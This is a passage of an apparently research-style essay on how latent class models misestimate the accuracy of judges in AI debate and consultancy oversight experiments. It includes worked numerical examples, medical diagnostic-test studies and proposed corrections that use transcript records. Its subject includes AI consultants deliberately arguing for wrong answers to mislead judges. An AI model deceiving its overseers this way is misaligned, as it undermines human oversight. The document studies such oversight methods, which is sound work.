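Suppose two judges and one expert from the worked example all read the same transcripts. True and false claims are equally common, and each rater is equally accurate on both. Within each kind of transcript, the raters' errors are independent. The covariance between the two judges' errors is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.09, so the judges agree on 80.5% of questions. Each judge agrees with the expert on 76%.

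The formulas for three raters given earlier use only these rates of agreement. For each judge, they give

$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{(2 \times 0.805-1)(2 \times 0.76-1)}{2 \times 0.76-1} = 0.61,$$

so the judge's estimated accuracy is 89%. For the expert,

$$(2k-1)^2 = \frac{(2 \times 0.76-1)^2}{2 \times 0.805-1} \approx 0.443,$$

which gives 83%. The full model, with separate sensitivities and specificities, gives the same results here because the example treats true and false claims alike. The judges are really right 75% of the time and the expert 90%, so the model has put them in the wrong order.

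The reason becomes clearer if we look at who is right when the raters disagree. The next table covers 4,000 questions:

| Pattern of answers | Questions | Majority actually right | Majority right according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 2,650 | 2,475 | 2,642 |
| Judges agree, expert differs | 570 | 135 | 530 |
| Expert agrees with only one judge | 780 | 690 | 650 |

When the expert disagrees with both judges, the expert is right 76% of the time, but the fitted model estimates that the judges are right in 93% of these cases. The model assumes that two raters can agree this often only by being accurate, so it attributes the disagreements to the expert's mistakes.

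Here the latent class is much closer to the answer that the transcript supports than to the true answer, which it is supposed to represent. Judges adopt the transcript's answer on 90% of sound transcripts, where it is right, and 85% of misleading ones, where it is wrong, or 89% overall. The expert does so on 95% of sound transcripts and 30% of misleading ones, or 82% overall. The model's accuracy estimates are almost the same, at 89% for the judges and 83% for the expert.

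The model produces this result because it is fitted to find two classes within which the raters' answers are independent. The judges' errors have a covariance of 0.09 when the questions are grouped by their true answers, but only 0.0004 when they are grouped by the answer the transcript supports. The second grouping fits the independence assumption much better, and nothing in the data shows that the first is the true one.

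Making the expert blind would not fix the estimate of the judges' accuracy. As the first equation shows, the expert's answers cancel out, and the estimate depends only on how often the judges agree with each other. The judges would still appear to be right 89% of the time. A blind expert would disagree with them more often, so the model's estimate of the expert's accuracy would fall from 83% to 76%.

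Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived formulas for the latent class estimates with three tests and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. They argue that researchers should justify their assumptions about dependence using knowledge of how the tests work. In a debate experiment, that knowledge would include who had read which transcripts.

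### Evidence from cases where the truth is known

Researchers can check a latent class model against a reliable reference when they have one. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes such a check with three hearing tests and 666 people. According to the reference, the first test missed 33.6% of people with impaired hearing and wrongly flagged 40.1% of those without. The latent class model estimated these rates at 15.9% and 12.9%, and it also underestimated both rates for the other two tests.

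Spencer also reports a survey in which 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad or failing grade. University records showed that 26.2% of those who had received a D or F denied it when asked directly, but the model's estimate was 2.1%. Someone who forgets or hides a bad grade will probably do so however the question is worded. The latent class therefore reflected whether people admitted to a bad grade more closely than whether they had one.

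Spencer builds on an earlier result by Uebersax to explain why such estimates tend to be optimistic. Under certain conditions, the model's latent class is in effect the one that minimizes the raters' error rates. One condition is that the truth has no further effect on the raters' answers once the latent class is fixed. This is nearly true of the judges in the worked example, who know little beyond the transcript, and the model underestimates their error rate. It is not true of the expert, who often knows the right answer whatever the transcript supports, and the model counts that extra knowledge as error.

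Vacek analysed the problem in 1985 for a method that uses two tests in two populations. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, summarises Vacek's finding that dependent errors can make the tests' estimated error rates too low and can bias the estimated frequency of the disease in either direction. Torrance then ran simulations with three or four raters in one population. Raters who shared errors usually looked more accurate than they were, while independent raters in the same group looked less accurate.

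Spencer describes an application of the two-population method that resembles two people judging a shared transcript. In 411 American trials for burglary and car theft, the trial judge and the jury each gave a verdict after hearing the same evidence. In the fitted model, judges acquitted 1.2% of guilty defendants and juries acquitted 19.2%. Spencer doubts the model's assumptions because cases differ in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence. He also points out that "guilty" can mean that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence proved it. Comparing two verdicts based on the same evidence can't easily distinguish these meanings. Similarly, comparing two verdicts on one transcript can't easily distinguish a true claim from a well-argued one.

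In the worked example, all three pairs of raters have positively dependent errors, yet the latent class model's estimate of the expert's accuracy is seven points too low. It is therefore not always safe to treat latent class estimates as an upper limit on accuracy, as some researchers do when they suspect dependence. *Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests*, a 2026 study of three tests for river blindness, does this on the grounds that positive dependence makes the model overstate sensitivity and specificity.

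### Why the misfit is hard to detect

With three raters, researchers can't use goodness of fit to detect that the model is wrong, because the model has seven unknowns and the data supply only seven independent numbers. In the worked example, the model reproduces every pattern's frequency exactly, but its accuracy estimates are badly wrong.

Assuming that the two judges are equally accurate, or that everyone does equally well on true and false claims, would reduce the number of unknowns and leave some data to test the model. But both assumptions are true in the example, so the model would still fit perfectly.

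With a fourth rater, as Torrance explains, there are 15 independent numbers and nine unknowns, which leaves six numbers for testing the model. But if the fourth rater is another judge who reads the same transcripts, the model can still match how often every pair of raters agrees. It then predicts that all four will agree or split two against two on 65.9% of questions, while the true figure is 67.1%. With 1,000 questions, this difference is smaller than one standard error, so a goodness-of-fit test would probably not detect it. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, also found problems with relying on such tests to detect violations of independence.

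### How strong the dependence has to be

Medical simulations often find smaller errors than those in the worked example. Torrance‐Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, report that ignoring dependence often causes relatively little bias, though the bias can be more serious when a disease is rare and the tests have low specificity. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) likewise found that bias was generally small when an unmeasured factor had a moderate effect on the tests. Covariance reached its largest possible value when the factor had two levels and a very strong effect on both tests. The worked example treats transcripts as this kind of factor.

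In a milder version of the example, misleading transcripts reduce the judges' accuracy from 80% to 55% and the expert's from 92% to 82%. Their overall accuracies are still 75% and 90%. The latent class model now estimates 77% for the judges and 89% for the expert, while scoring the judges against the expert's key gives 71%. The model is closer to the truth, which fits the finding in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. In the original example the key was closer, with an error of one point compared with 14 for the model.

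The consultancy judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues fall between these two cases. With the covariance of about 0.05 estimated earlier, two of them reading the same transcripts would have agreed on about 63% of claims. If a third rater agreed equally often with each of them, a latent class model would estimate their accuracy at about 76%, although they would be right only about 60% of the time.

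## Whether latent class models with dependence terms capture the problem

The ordinary latent class model estimated the judges' accuracy in the worked example at 89% when it was only 75%, because the model assumed that their errors were independent. One remedy is to estimate the dependence along with the accuracies, and medical statisticians have been developing models that do this since the 1980s. These models can work well when researchers already know which tests share errors and also have tests that don't, but they are much worse at finding shared errors from agreement data alone.

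### Three kinds of model

The following models keep the two latent classes, true claims and false claims, but let raters' answers depend on each other within a class.

The simplest adds a covariance for each pair of raters, like the one that Lewis and Torgerson add for medical tests. For two raters and a true claim, the probability of the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1,y_2 \mid \text{true}) = Se_1^{\,y_1}(1-Se_1)^{1-y_1}\,Se_2^{\,y_2}(1-Se_2)^{1-y_2} + (-1)^{y_1-y_2}\,c_{\text{true}}.$$

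The last term adds $c_{\text{true}}$ when the raters agree and subtracts it when they differ. Dendukuri and Joseph described a Bayesian version of this model in 2001.

Pairwise dependence terms can miss part of the effect of a shared transcript, because the transcript may mislead a whole group of judges at once. Three judges from the worked example would all be wrong on 12.4% of questions, but a model with their correct accuracies and pairwise covariances and no three-way term predicts 8.3%.

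Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a different approach in 1996, the *random-effects* latent class model. It adds a hidden quantity $t$ for each question, which affects all the raters together:

$$P(Y_j = 1 \mid d, t) = \Phi(a_{jd} + b_{jd}\,t), \qquad t \sim N(0,1).$$

Here $Y_j = 1$ means that rater $j$ answers "true", and $d$ is the class of the claim. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, $\Phi(0)$ is 0.5 and $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84. The number $a_{jd}$ sets how readily rater $j$ answers "true" for claims in class $d$ when $t$ is zero, and the *loading* $b_{jd}$ sets how strongly $t$ affects those answers. If every loading is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary model. Averaging over $t$ gives the rater's overall sensitivity, $\Phi\big(a_{j1}/\sqrt{1+b_{j1}^2}\big)$.

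In an oversight experiment, $t$ would stand for how strongly a transcript pushes readers towards "true", compared with the transcripts for other claims in the same class. A misleading transcript would have a very low $t$ if the claim is true and a very high $t$ if it is false.

The *multivariate probit* model gives each rater a hidden score and assumes the rater says "true" when the score is above zero. Within each class, the scores follow a joint normal distribution in which every pair of raters has its own correlation. If $\mu_{jd}$ is rater $j$'s average score in class $d$, sensitivity is $\Phi(\mu_{j1})$ and specificity is $\Phi(-\mu_{j0})$. Researchers can set the correlation to zero for pairs they believe to be independent (Cerullo, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Meta-analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests with an imperfect gold standard*).

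The random-effects model is a restricted version of the multivariate probit, as Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, point out. It forces the correlation between the scores of raters $i$ and $j$ to be

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{b_i b_j}{\sqrt{(1+b_i^2)(1+b_j^2)}}.$$

These correlations are between hidden scores, and they are usually larger than the correlations between errors. For two judges who are each right 75% of the time, a score correlation of 0.71 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.48 and a covariance $c$ of 0.09, the value in the worked example.

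### How much the data can determine

With $J$ raters, the data supply $2^J - 1$ independent numbers and the basic model has $2J+1$ unknowns. Dependence terms add more:

| Raters | Independent numbers in the data | Basic model | One random effect, with a loading for each rater and class | A covariance or correlation for every pair in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 17 | 21 |
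| 5 | 31 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 25 | 43 |

With three raters, a two-class model has no degrees of freedom left to estimate dependence between raters. Four raters leave six, but estimating dependence for all six pairs in both classes requires 12 covariances. Allowing dependence only when raters judge true claims requires six, which brings the model to 15 parameters and leaves no degrees of freedom to test whether it fits.

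Researchers often reduce the number of unknowns by giving several raters the same loading. If all the raters share one loading in both classes, the random effect adds only one unknown, and four raters are enough by this count. But a shared loading assumes that a transcript influences a specialist as much as it influences the judge.

Even with enough data by this count, the quantities may not be identifiable, because several sets of values may still predict the same frequencies. Cerullo and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model without enough information might estimate one test's sensitivity as both 0.20 and 0.80.

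### What priors contribute

Most of these studies use Bayesian methods, which require a *prior* for each unknown, a probability distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. Priors let researchers fit models with more unknowns than the data can determine, but the answers then depend on the priors, however many questions the experiment includes.

Suppose researchers fit the two judges and the expert from the worked example, allowing for dependence between the judges but not between a judge and the expert. In the simplified case where true and false claims are alike, the rates of agreement give two equations:

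$$(2a-1)^2 + 4c = 0.61, \qquad (2a-1)(2k-1) = 0.52,$$

where $a$ is the judges' accuracy, $k$ is the expert's and $c$ is the covariance between the judges' errors. Two equations can't determine three unknowns, and every row of the following table reproduces all the data exactly.

| Judges' accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Covariance between judges |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 100% | 0.085 |
| 80% | 93% | 0.063 |
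| 85% | 87% | 0.030 |
| 89% | 83% | 0 |

A prior that favours accurate experts would move the estimates towards the top row, and one that favours small covariances would move them towards the bottom. The true values, 75% and 90%, are not in any row, because the expert also read the transcripts and shares some of the judges' errors. Allowing for that dependence widens the range further. If the model sets no limit on the dependence between any pair, the data are consistent even with answers that have no relation to the truth.

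Priors that look neutral can also contain assumptions that researchers didn't intend. Dendukuri and Joseph suggested letting each loading take any value from 0 to 5 with equal probability. Cerullo and colleagues calculated in 2025 that this prior implies a typical correlation of 0.78 between two tests' scores, with 95% of the prior probability between 0.05 and 0.95. It would therefore favor strong dependence before researchers had seen any data.

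A prior can help if it contains real information, such as how accurate a group of experts was on similar questions that someone later settled by measurement. But that information would come from outside the agreement data, and the experts must have worked under the same conditions, because their accuracy without transcripts is a poor guide to their accuracy after reading them.

### Whether a random effect can stand for a transcript

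The strongest argument for the random-effects model is that it resembles the causal process, since $t$, like a transcript, affects all readers at once. But questions also differ in difficulty, which affects blind raters too, and a single $t$ has to represent both influences.

Suppose two judges read the transcripts and two experts don't. Difficulty gives every pair of hidden scores a correlation of 0.3, and the shared transcripts raise the correlation between the two judges' scores to 0.6. If the loadings are set to match the correlation between the judges and the correlation between the experts, the formula above forces the correlation between a judge and an expert to be $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.3} = 0.42$, when it is really 0.3. The model therefore overstates the dependence between the judges and the experts who write the answer key, which is the dependence that distorts the judges' scores.

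Adding a second random effect, $u$, solves this particular problem:

$$P(Y_j=1 \mid d,t,u) = \Phi(a_{jd} + b_{jd}\,t + g_{jd}\,u).$$

Now $t$ stands for the difficulty of the question and $u$ for the transcript. The loading $g$ is zero for blind raters because they haven't read the transcript. A multivariate probit can represent the same pattern by giving each pair of raters its own correlation.

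Experiments with several transcripts per question need more than one random effect $u$. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) describe the medical equivalent in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, where a single random effect can't represent two pairs of tests that are dependent within each pair but not between pairs. Two pairs of judges could produce this pattern if each pair read a different transcript.

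Some versions of the model, including the one Cerullo and colleagues tested in 2025, also require every loading to be positive. They would fail if a slick argument persuaded the judge but made the expert suspicious. This problem is easier to fix, since both a random-effects model and a multivariate probit can allow negative dependence.

### When a misleading argument acts as a switch

A normal variable describes transcripts that range gradually from very misleading to very helpful, with most near the middle. But transcripts may instead fall into two groups, those that contain a false claim their readers can't detect and those that don't. The worked example assumes two such groups, with judges right 90% of the time after a sound transcript and 15% of the time after a misleading one.

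Suppose four of those judges read every transcript, and true and false claims are equally common. The judges will be unanimous on 63% of questions, split three to one on 31% and split evenly on 6%. To match their true accuracy of 75% and covariance of 0.09, the random-effects model would need a loading of about 1.6. It would then predict even splits on about 10.6% of questions, when the real figure is 5.8%. An analyst would conclude that these parameter values fit badly.

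The loading values that fit the data are wrong. With a loading of about 0.1, the model reproduces all the splits exactly and estimates the judges' accuracy at 89%, almost the same as the ordinary model's estimate.

Albert and Dodd's *finite mixture* model comes closer to a switch, because it divides questions into separate groups instead of placing them on a continuous scale. Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* describes it and the random-effects model as the basis of several recent approaches. But even a model with the right kind of switch can't recover the judges' accuracy here. If judges are right with probability $p$ after a certain kind of transcript, how evenly they split depends only on $p(1-p)$, which is the same for 15% as for 85%. The data therefore look the same whether one transcript in five misleads most of the judges or only makes a few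 more of them careless.

| Model | Judges' accuracy | Covariance | Even splits per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, with judges 15% right after one transcript in five (the truth) | 75% | 0.09 | 58 |
| Switch, with judges 85% right after one transcript in five | 89% | 0.0004 | 58 |
| Random effect, best fit | 89% | 0.0004 | 58 |
| Independence | 89% | 0 | 57 |

A fifth judge would not help, because the first three models would still agree exactly. With six judges, the random-effects model would differ from the truth on only about one question in 10,000.

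*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* defends the independence assumption as testable. It suggests that with more than three tests, researchers can add correlation terms and see whether the fit improves. Its analysis of laboratory methods for identifying a genetic variant found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. That may well be right for laboratory methods, but the same check would probably miss the problem with the four judges above, because independence predicts 57 even splits per 1,000 questions and the actual number is 58.

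Spencer also shows mathematically that the latent class can still differ from the truth after researchers add a random effect. When it does, the estimated error rates will be too low under conditions similar to those for the basic model.

A blind expert can in principle provide the missing information. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the judges', would agree with unanimous judges 77% of the time and with a three-to-one majority 70% of the time. If the judges were really right 89% of the time, those rates would be 76% and 75%. With 1,000 questions, the difference on the three-to-one splits would be about two standard errors. But question difficulty could produce the same drop from 77% to 70%, because hard questions may both divide the judges and cause the expert to make mistakes. Analysts would need another way to separate the two explanations.

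### Models that fit equally well but disagree

Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that this problem is general. Models with different dependence structures can fit the same data equally well but give different sensitivities and specificities. According to a research summary from the US National Institutes of Health, it is generally nearly impossible to tell the competing models apart.

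More raters help, but perhaps not enough to matter in practice. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a 2021 review of methods for evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, earlier simulations found that with ten tests or fewer, a random effect is usually very hard to distinguish from a finite mixture. Few oversight experiments have more than ten raters answering every question.

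The choice of dependence terms can change the estimates substantially. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, the 2023 simulation study, also reanalysed real data on five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. Four of the tests detected antibodies and the fifth was a bacterial culture. The study estimated that culture detected 60% of infections if the antibody tests were dependent only among infected patients, 74% if only among uninfected patients, and 67% if in both groups. The model with dependence in both groups predicted the data best, but the other two did almost as well, and the true figure is unknown.

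Albert and Dodd later studied what happens when researchers know the true answer in some cases. According to the NIH summary, knowing it in even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence structure. The equivalent in an oversight experiment would be to settle a sample of the questions with a highly reliable source that doesn't depend on the AI's arguments.

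### How the models perform in simulations

Simulations let researchers compare a model's estimates with known true values. In the 2023 study, each simulated dataset contained results for 500 people on five tests. Four of the tests could share errors and the fifth was independent of them, which resembles having four exposed judges and one blind expert. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each pattern of dependence and fitted five models to each dataset.

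The results support adding dependence terms when researchers know where the dependence is. When the four tests shared errors among infected people, the independence model's 95% intervals for the fifth test's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of datasets. Adding a random effect for infected people raised this coverage to 97%. For the sensitivities of the four dependent tests, coverage rose from 80% to 96%. Ignoring the dependence therefore distorted the estimates for the independent test most, much as the ordinary model underrated the expert in the worked example.

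But the researchers generated the shared errors with a normal random effect, then fitted a model of the same form with the same four tests marked as dependent. An analyst of a debate experiment could not be sure that either choice matched the real errors. The most flexible model, which allowed dependence in both classes, failed the study's checks on its calculations in 3% to 13% of datasets.

Researchers who don't know which tests share errors often fit the independence model first, then look for pairs of tests that it describes badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this strategy on four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors. They used 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, disease frequency, test accuracy and strength of dependence.

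One common check compares the correlation between each pair of tests in the data with the correlation that the fitted model predicts. It flagged the dependent tests, 1 and 2, in 12.1% of datasets and the independent tests, 3 and 4, in 64.9%. Stronger dependence between tests 1 and 2 made the results worse. The check also flagged tests 3 and 4 more often in larger samples, including 80% of the time with 5,000 people.

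This happens because the independence model tends to fit the pair that agrees most often. When all four tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity and half the people had the disease, tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people and every other pair agreed on 82%. The fitted model nearly matched the 87% by overstating the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 and understating the specificity of tests 3 and 4. It then predicted only 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, so the misfit appeared in that pair.

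If two judges read the same transcripts and two experts worked independently, this check could easily lead researchers to suspect that the experts shared errors. The check did work in some cases where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, because the model then fitted the accurate pair. It might therefore be reliable when blind experts are far more accurate than the judges, but in the cases where it worked, the independence model's estimates were already close to correct.

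The check was better at detecting that a problem existed. It flagged at least one pair in 74% of datasets, while two overall tests of fit detected a problem in 65% and 68%. Ignoring the dependence overstated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by a median of about nine percentage points.

Cerullo and colleagues (2025) compared the random-effects model with the multivariate probit. In one of their scenarios, five tests had sensitivities between 55% and 70%, and the correlations between their scores among people with the disease ranged from 0.10 to 0.65. The table shows the sum of the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points, with ranges covering different priors.

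| Model | 300 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate probit, best prior | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Independence | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| One random effect | 11.1–12.4 | 13.3–13.7 |

With more data, the random-effects model did worse than the model that ignored dependence. Five loadings in each class could not reproduce ten different correlations, and because the same loadings also help to determine the accuracies, the poor fit distorted those too. A larger sample narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. With 3,000 people, the model's 95% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 53% to 69% of the time. The models ranked similarly at that sample size in a scenario with more sensitive tests.

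This matters for oversight experiments, where correlations could easily vary as much. Two judges who read the same transcript might share many errors, while a judge and a blind expert share few. The multivariate probit performed much better with such variation, but it had some advantages in this comparison. The researchers used it to generate the data and gave every dependence model an informative prior for one test's accuracy. The best prior also required positive correlations among some tests but not others. Choosing such a prior for a debate experiment would require knowing roughly which raters shared errors.

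Fitting every possible dependence is not a practical way around this. Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) tried it with a *log-linear* model, which has a term for each pair of tests to raise or lower the probability that they agree. They used priors that pull unnecessary terms towards zero. When they allowed dependence among all five tests in both classes, the calculations reached a stable answer in 78% of datasets overall, but in only 43% to 59% of the largest ones.

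A latent class model can need a lot of data even when it is correctly specified. In one setting, Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated data on 2,000 people and fitted the same model that had generated the data, with the correct pairs of tests marked as dependent. The model still overstated the sensitivity of two tests by about seven percentage points on average. When raters take the place of tests, each question that they all answer takes the place of a person. Khan and colleagues had 400 such questions for their AI judges and 47 in their main test with human judges.

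These four simulation studies don't show how well the models would estimate accuracy if an argument misleads either most of its readers or hardly any, because none of them generated errors in that pattern.

### A favourable case

Dependence terms appear to have worked well in a study of tests for campylobacter, a common bacterial cause of diarrhoea. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, analysed 623 stool samples from two French hospitals. Each sample went through five tests: a bacterial culture, a DNA test, and three immunoenzymatic tests, which use antibodies to detect the bacterium's proteins. Culture is the usual reference test, but it misses some infections because the bacteria die easily.

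The researchers expected the three immunoenzymatic tests to make some of the same errors because they use similar technology. They compared a model with independent errors, a model with one random effect for all five tests and a model with a random effect for only those three. They used the *Akaike information criterion*, a score that falls as a model fits the data better and rises with each extra unknown, so lower is better. Compared with independence, the random effect for all five tests lowered the score by 17.6, and the one for the three similar tests lowered it by 29.6. Both dependence models had the same number of unknowns, so the difference between their scores came entirely from fit.

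The model with dependence among the three similar tests better predicted the number of samples that tested positive on every test. It predicted 40.2 and the independence model predicted 34.2, while the actual number was 41. The dependence model estimated that culture detects 82% of infections and that two of the immunoenzymatic tests detect 97% or more. Removing any one of the three similar tests made little difference to the other estimates.

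The evidence for the model's fit has limits. Only 17 of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred, and only 10 occurred in three or more samples. The preferred model only narrowly passed its overall tests of fit, and checks on individual pairs still found a problem with two of them. The estimates also could not be checked against a better reference.

Still, two features of the study would help in a debate experiment. Asselineau and colleagues knew from biology which tests were likely to share errors, so they didn't have to infer it from the results. They also had two tests, culture and the DNA test, that worked differently from the other three and from each other. A comparable debate experiment might have three judges who read the same transcripts and two experts who don't see the transcripts and use different methods, such as a laboratory measurement and a calculation.

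## Using the record of who read what, and bounds without a model

Asselineau and colleagues knew which tests were likely to share errors, but not what had gone wrong in any one stool sample. Medical researchers rarely observe the cause of a shared error. Researchers running an oversight experiment can observe one of the main causes, because the logs record every transcript, who read it and, in consultancy, which answer the AI argued for. Analysts can put these facts into the model instead of inferring dependence from patterns of agreement. No published oversight experiment appears to have done this, so the next two methods are derived here rather than taken from published work.

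### Fitting the model by side argued

Everyone who reads a consultancy transcript sees the same side of the argument, and that alone can make their errors coincide. As Khan and colleagues point out, a judge who sees no evidence against the consultant can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. They attribute 74 of the judges' mistakes to failing to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, and only 14 to believing such a consultant despite seeing no plausible evidence.

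Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random, which makes it useful for analysis. Suppose three raters read the same consultancy transcript about each claim. Analysts can sort the claims into those where the consultant argued "true" and those where the consultant argued "false", then fit a latent class model to both groups together. Let $h_j$ be rater $j$'s accuracy when the consultant is right and $w_j$ the same rater's accuracy when the consultant is wrong. When the consultant argues "true", the probability of a pattern of answers is

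$$P(y \mid \text{argued true}) = \pi \prod_{j=1}^{3} h_j^{\,y_j}(1-h_j)^{1-y_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{3} (1-w_j)^{y_j}\,w_j^{\,1-y_j}.$$

When the consultant argues "false", $h_j$ and $w_j$ change places. Each group has eight patterns and supplies seven independent numbers, so there are 14 numbers for seven unknowns: $\pi$ and two accuracies for each rater. The model needs four assumptions:

- A fair coin decides the side, so the share of true claims is the same in both groups.
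- Once the true answer and the side are fixed, the raters' answers are independent.
- Accuracy depends on whether the consultant is right, but not on whether the claim is true or false.
- Each rater sides with right consultants more often than with wrong ones, which rules out the mirror-image solution.

Under these assumptions, a short formula shows what the split achieves. Let $m_j$ be the share of sessions in which rater $j$ sides with the consultant, and $a_j$ the rater's overall accuracy, which is the average of $h_j$ and $w_j$. Then the rate of agreement between raters 1 and 2 satisfies

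$$2A_{12}-1 = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1) + (2m_1-1)(2m_2-1).$$

The ordinary model has only the first product on the right. The second is the agreement that arises because both raters tend to believe, or disbelieve, the consultant. Analysts can calculate it from the records without knowing any correct answers, subtract it, and solve for the accuracies as before.

The correction would be large for judges like those of Rahman and colleagues, who sided with right consultants 84% of the time and with wrong ones 63% of the time. If three such judges read the same transcripts, any two would agree on about 63% of claims, so with $A$ as the agreement rate, $2A-1$ is 0.265. They side with the consultant 73.5% of the time, which accounts for (2 × 0.735 − 1)² = 0.221 of this. The remaining 0.044 comes from accuracy. Its square root is 0.21, so the estimated accuracy is (1 + 0.21)/2 = 60.5%, which is correct.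 The ordinary model would have estimated 76%.

The split makes little difference with other consultants. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges questioning AI consultants were right 74% of the time when the consultant was honest and 87% when it was dishonest, perhaps because the AI lied badly. These judges sided with the consultant in fewer than half the sessions, and the correction would lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

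The split removes the dependence due to the side, but not the dependence due to how well the consultant argued. Some wrong consultants are more convincing than others, and a convincing one may mislead all three raters. Suppose the chance that a reader sides with the consultant varies between transcripts, even among consultants who are all right or all wrong, with a standard deviation of $s$. This adds $4s^2$ to the part of the agreement that the formula attributes to accuracy. For judges who are really right 60.5% of the time, the estimates would be:

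| Standard deviation $s$ | Estimate ignoring the side | Estimate using the side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 60.5% |
| 10 percentage points | 78% | 64.5% |
| 20 percentage points | 83% | 73% |

The seven spare numbers (14 observed, less seven unknowns) are a weaker check for this problem than their count suggests. If true and false claims are equally common, the third assumption implies that raters will side with the consultant in the same patterns in both groups, so most of the spare numbers only test whether the two groups match. Analysts who doubt the third assumption can give each rater separate accuracies for the two sides, but that raises the number of unknowns to 13 and leaves only one spare number to test the model.

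Debate transcripts can't be split this way because each contains arguments for both sides. They differ in which debater was right, but sorting by that would require knowing the answers. Experimenters could create a substitute by giving a randomly chosen debater an advantage, as Liu and colleagues did when they rewrote one side's speeches. But sorting their debates by the favoured side would remove only the covariance caused by the rewriting, about 0.007.

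### Separating the transcript from the question

A more general approach is to generate several transcripts for each question. If every judge reads the same transcript on a question, a misleading transcript and a hard question have the same effect on the data. Two transcripts per question can separate them. Suppose a judge's chance of being right on question $q$ after reading transcript $k$ is

$$a + e_q + f_{qk},$$

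where $e_q$ belongs to the question and $f_{qk}$ to the particular transcript, and the two are unrelated. Judges who read the same transcript share both terms, while judges who read different transcripts on the same question share only $e_q$. The covariances are therefore

$$c_{\text{same}} = \operatorname{Var}(e_q)+\operatorname{Var}(f_{qk}), \qquad c_{\text{different}} = \operatorname{Var}(e_q).$$

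The difference between them is the transcript's contribution, and measuring it doesn't require an answer key. With two possible answers, agreement rises by twice the covariance, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(f_{qk}) = \frac{A_{\text{same}}-A_{\text{different}}}{2}.$$

If judges agree on 80% of questions after reading the same transcript and 74% after reading different ones, the transcripts contribute 0.03 to the covariance between two judges' errors. With 100 questions, two transcripts per question and two judges per transcript, the standard error of the six-point difference would be about three points. The method assumes that transcripts are assigned to judges at random.

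The main test by Khan and colleagues comes close to this design, because GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts as the human judges. Researchers could compare how often a person and the model agreed after reading the same debate with how often they agreed after reading different debates on the same question. With only 47 questions, the result would be imprecise.

If the AI makes the same misleading argument in every transcript, $e_q$ includes that argument's effect, and only blind raters can separate this effect from ordinary difficulty.

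### Three methods for combining AI verdicts

Three methods published in 2026 allow for dependence among AI raters. They are designed to find the right label for each item, not to measure each rater's accuracy, but reliable labels could serve as an answer key for measuring it.

**Ising models.** Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. For a claim whose true label is $d$, the probability of a set of votes is

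$$P(y \mid d) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_{jd}\,y_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jkd}\,y_j y_k\Big).$$

Here $h_{jd}$ sets how readily judge $j$ votes 1, and $W_{jkd}$ raises or lowers the chance that judges $j$ and $k$ both vote 1. The fitting procedure starts with guessed labels, then alternates between estimating $h$ and $W$ from the labels and using those estimates to improve the labels. If the couplings $W$ are the same for both labels, the best decision is a weighted vote. If they differ, the pattern of agreement among the judges is also evidence about the label.

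An example with three judges shows how much the couplings can matter. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote together, and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one item, judges 2 and 3 vote for label 1, and judge 1 votes for label 0. A method that uses each judge's accuracy but assumes independence gives label 1 a probability of 97%. The correct probability is 4%, because this pattern of votes is very rare when the label is 1.

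With six AI judges, the Ising model with separate couplings for each label was right on 90% of items in a relevance test, 79% in a toxicity test and 68% in a summary test. A weighted vote that assumed independence scored 82%, 72% and 61%. The summary test is the closest match to misleading arguments, because the wrong summaries were written to resemble correct ones.

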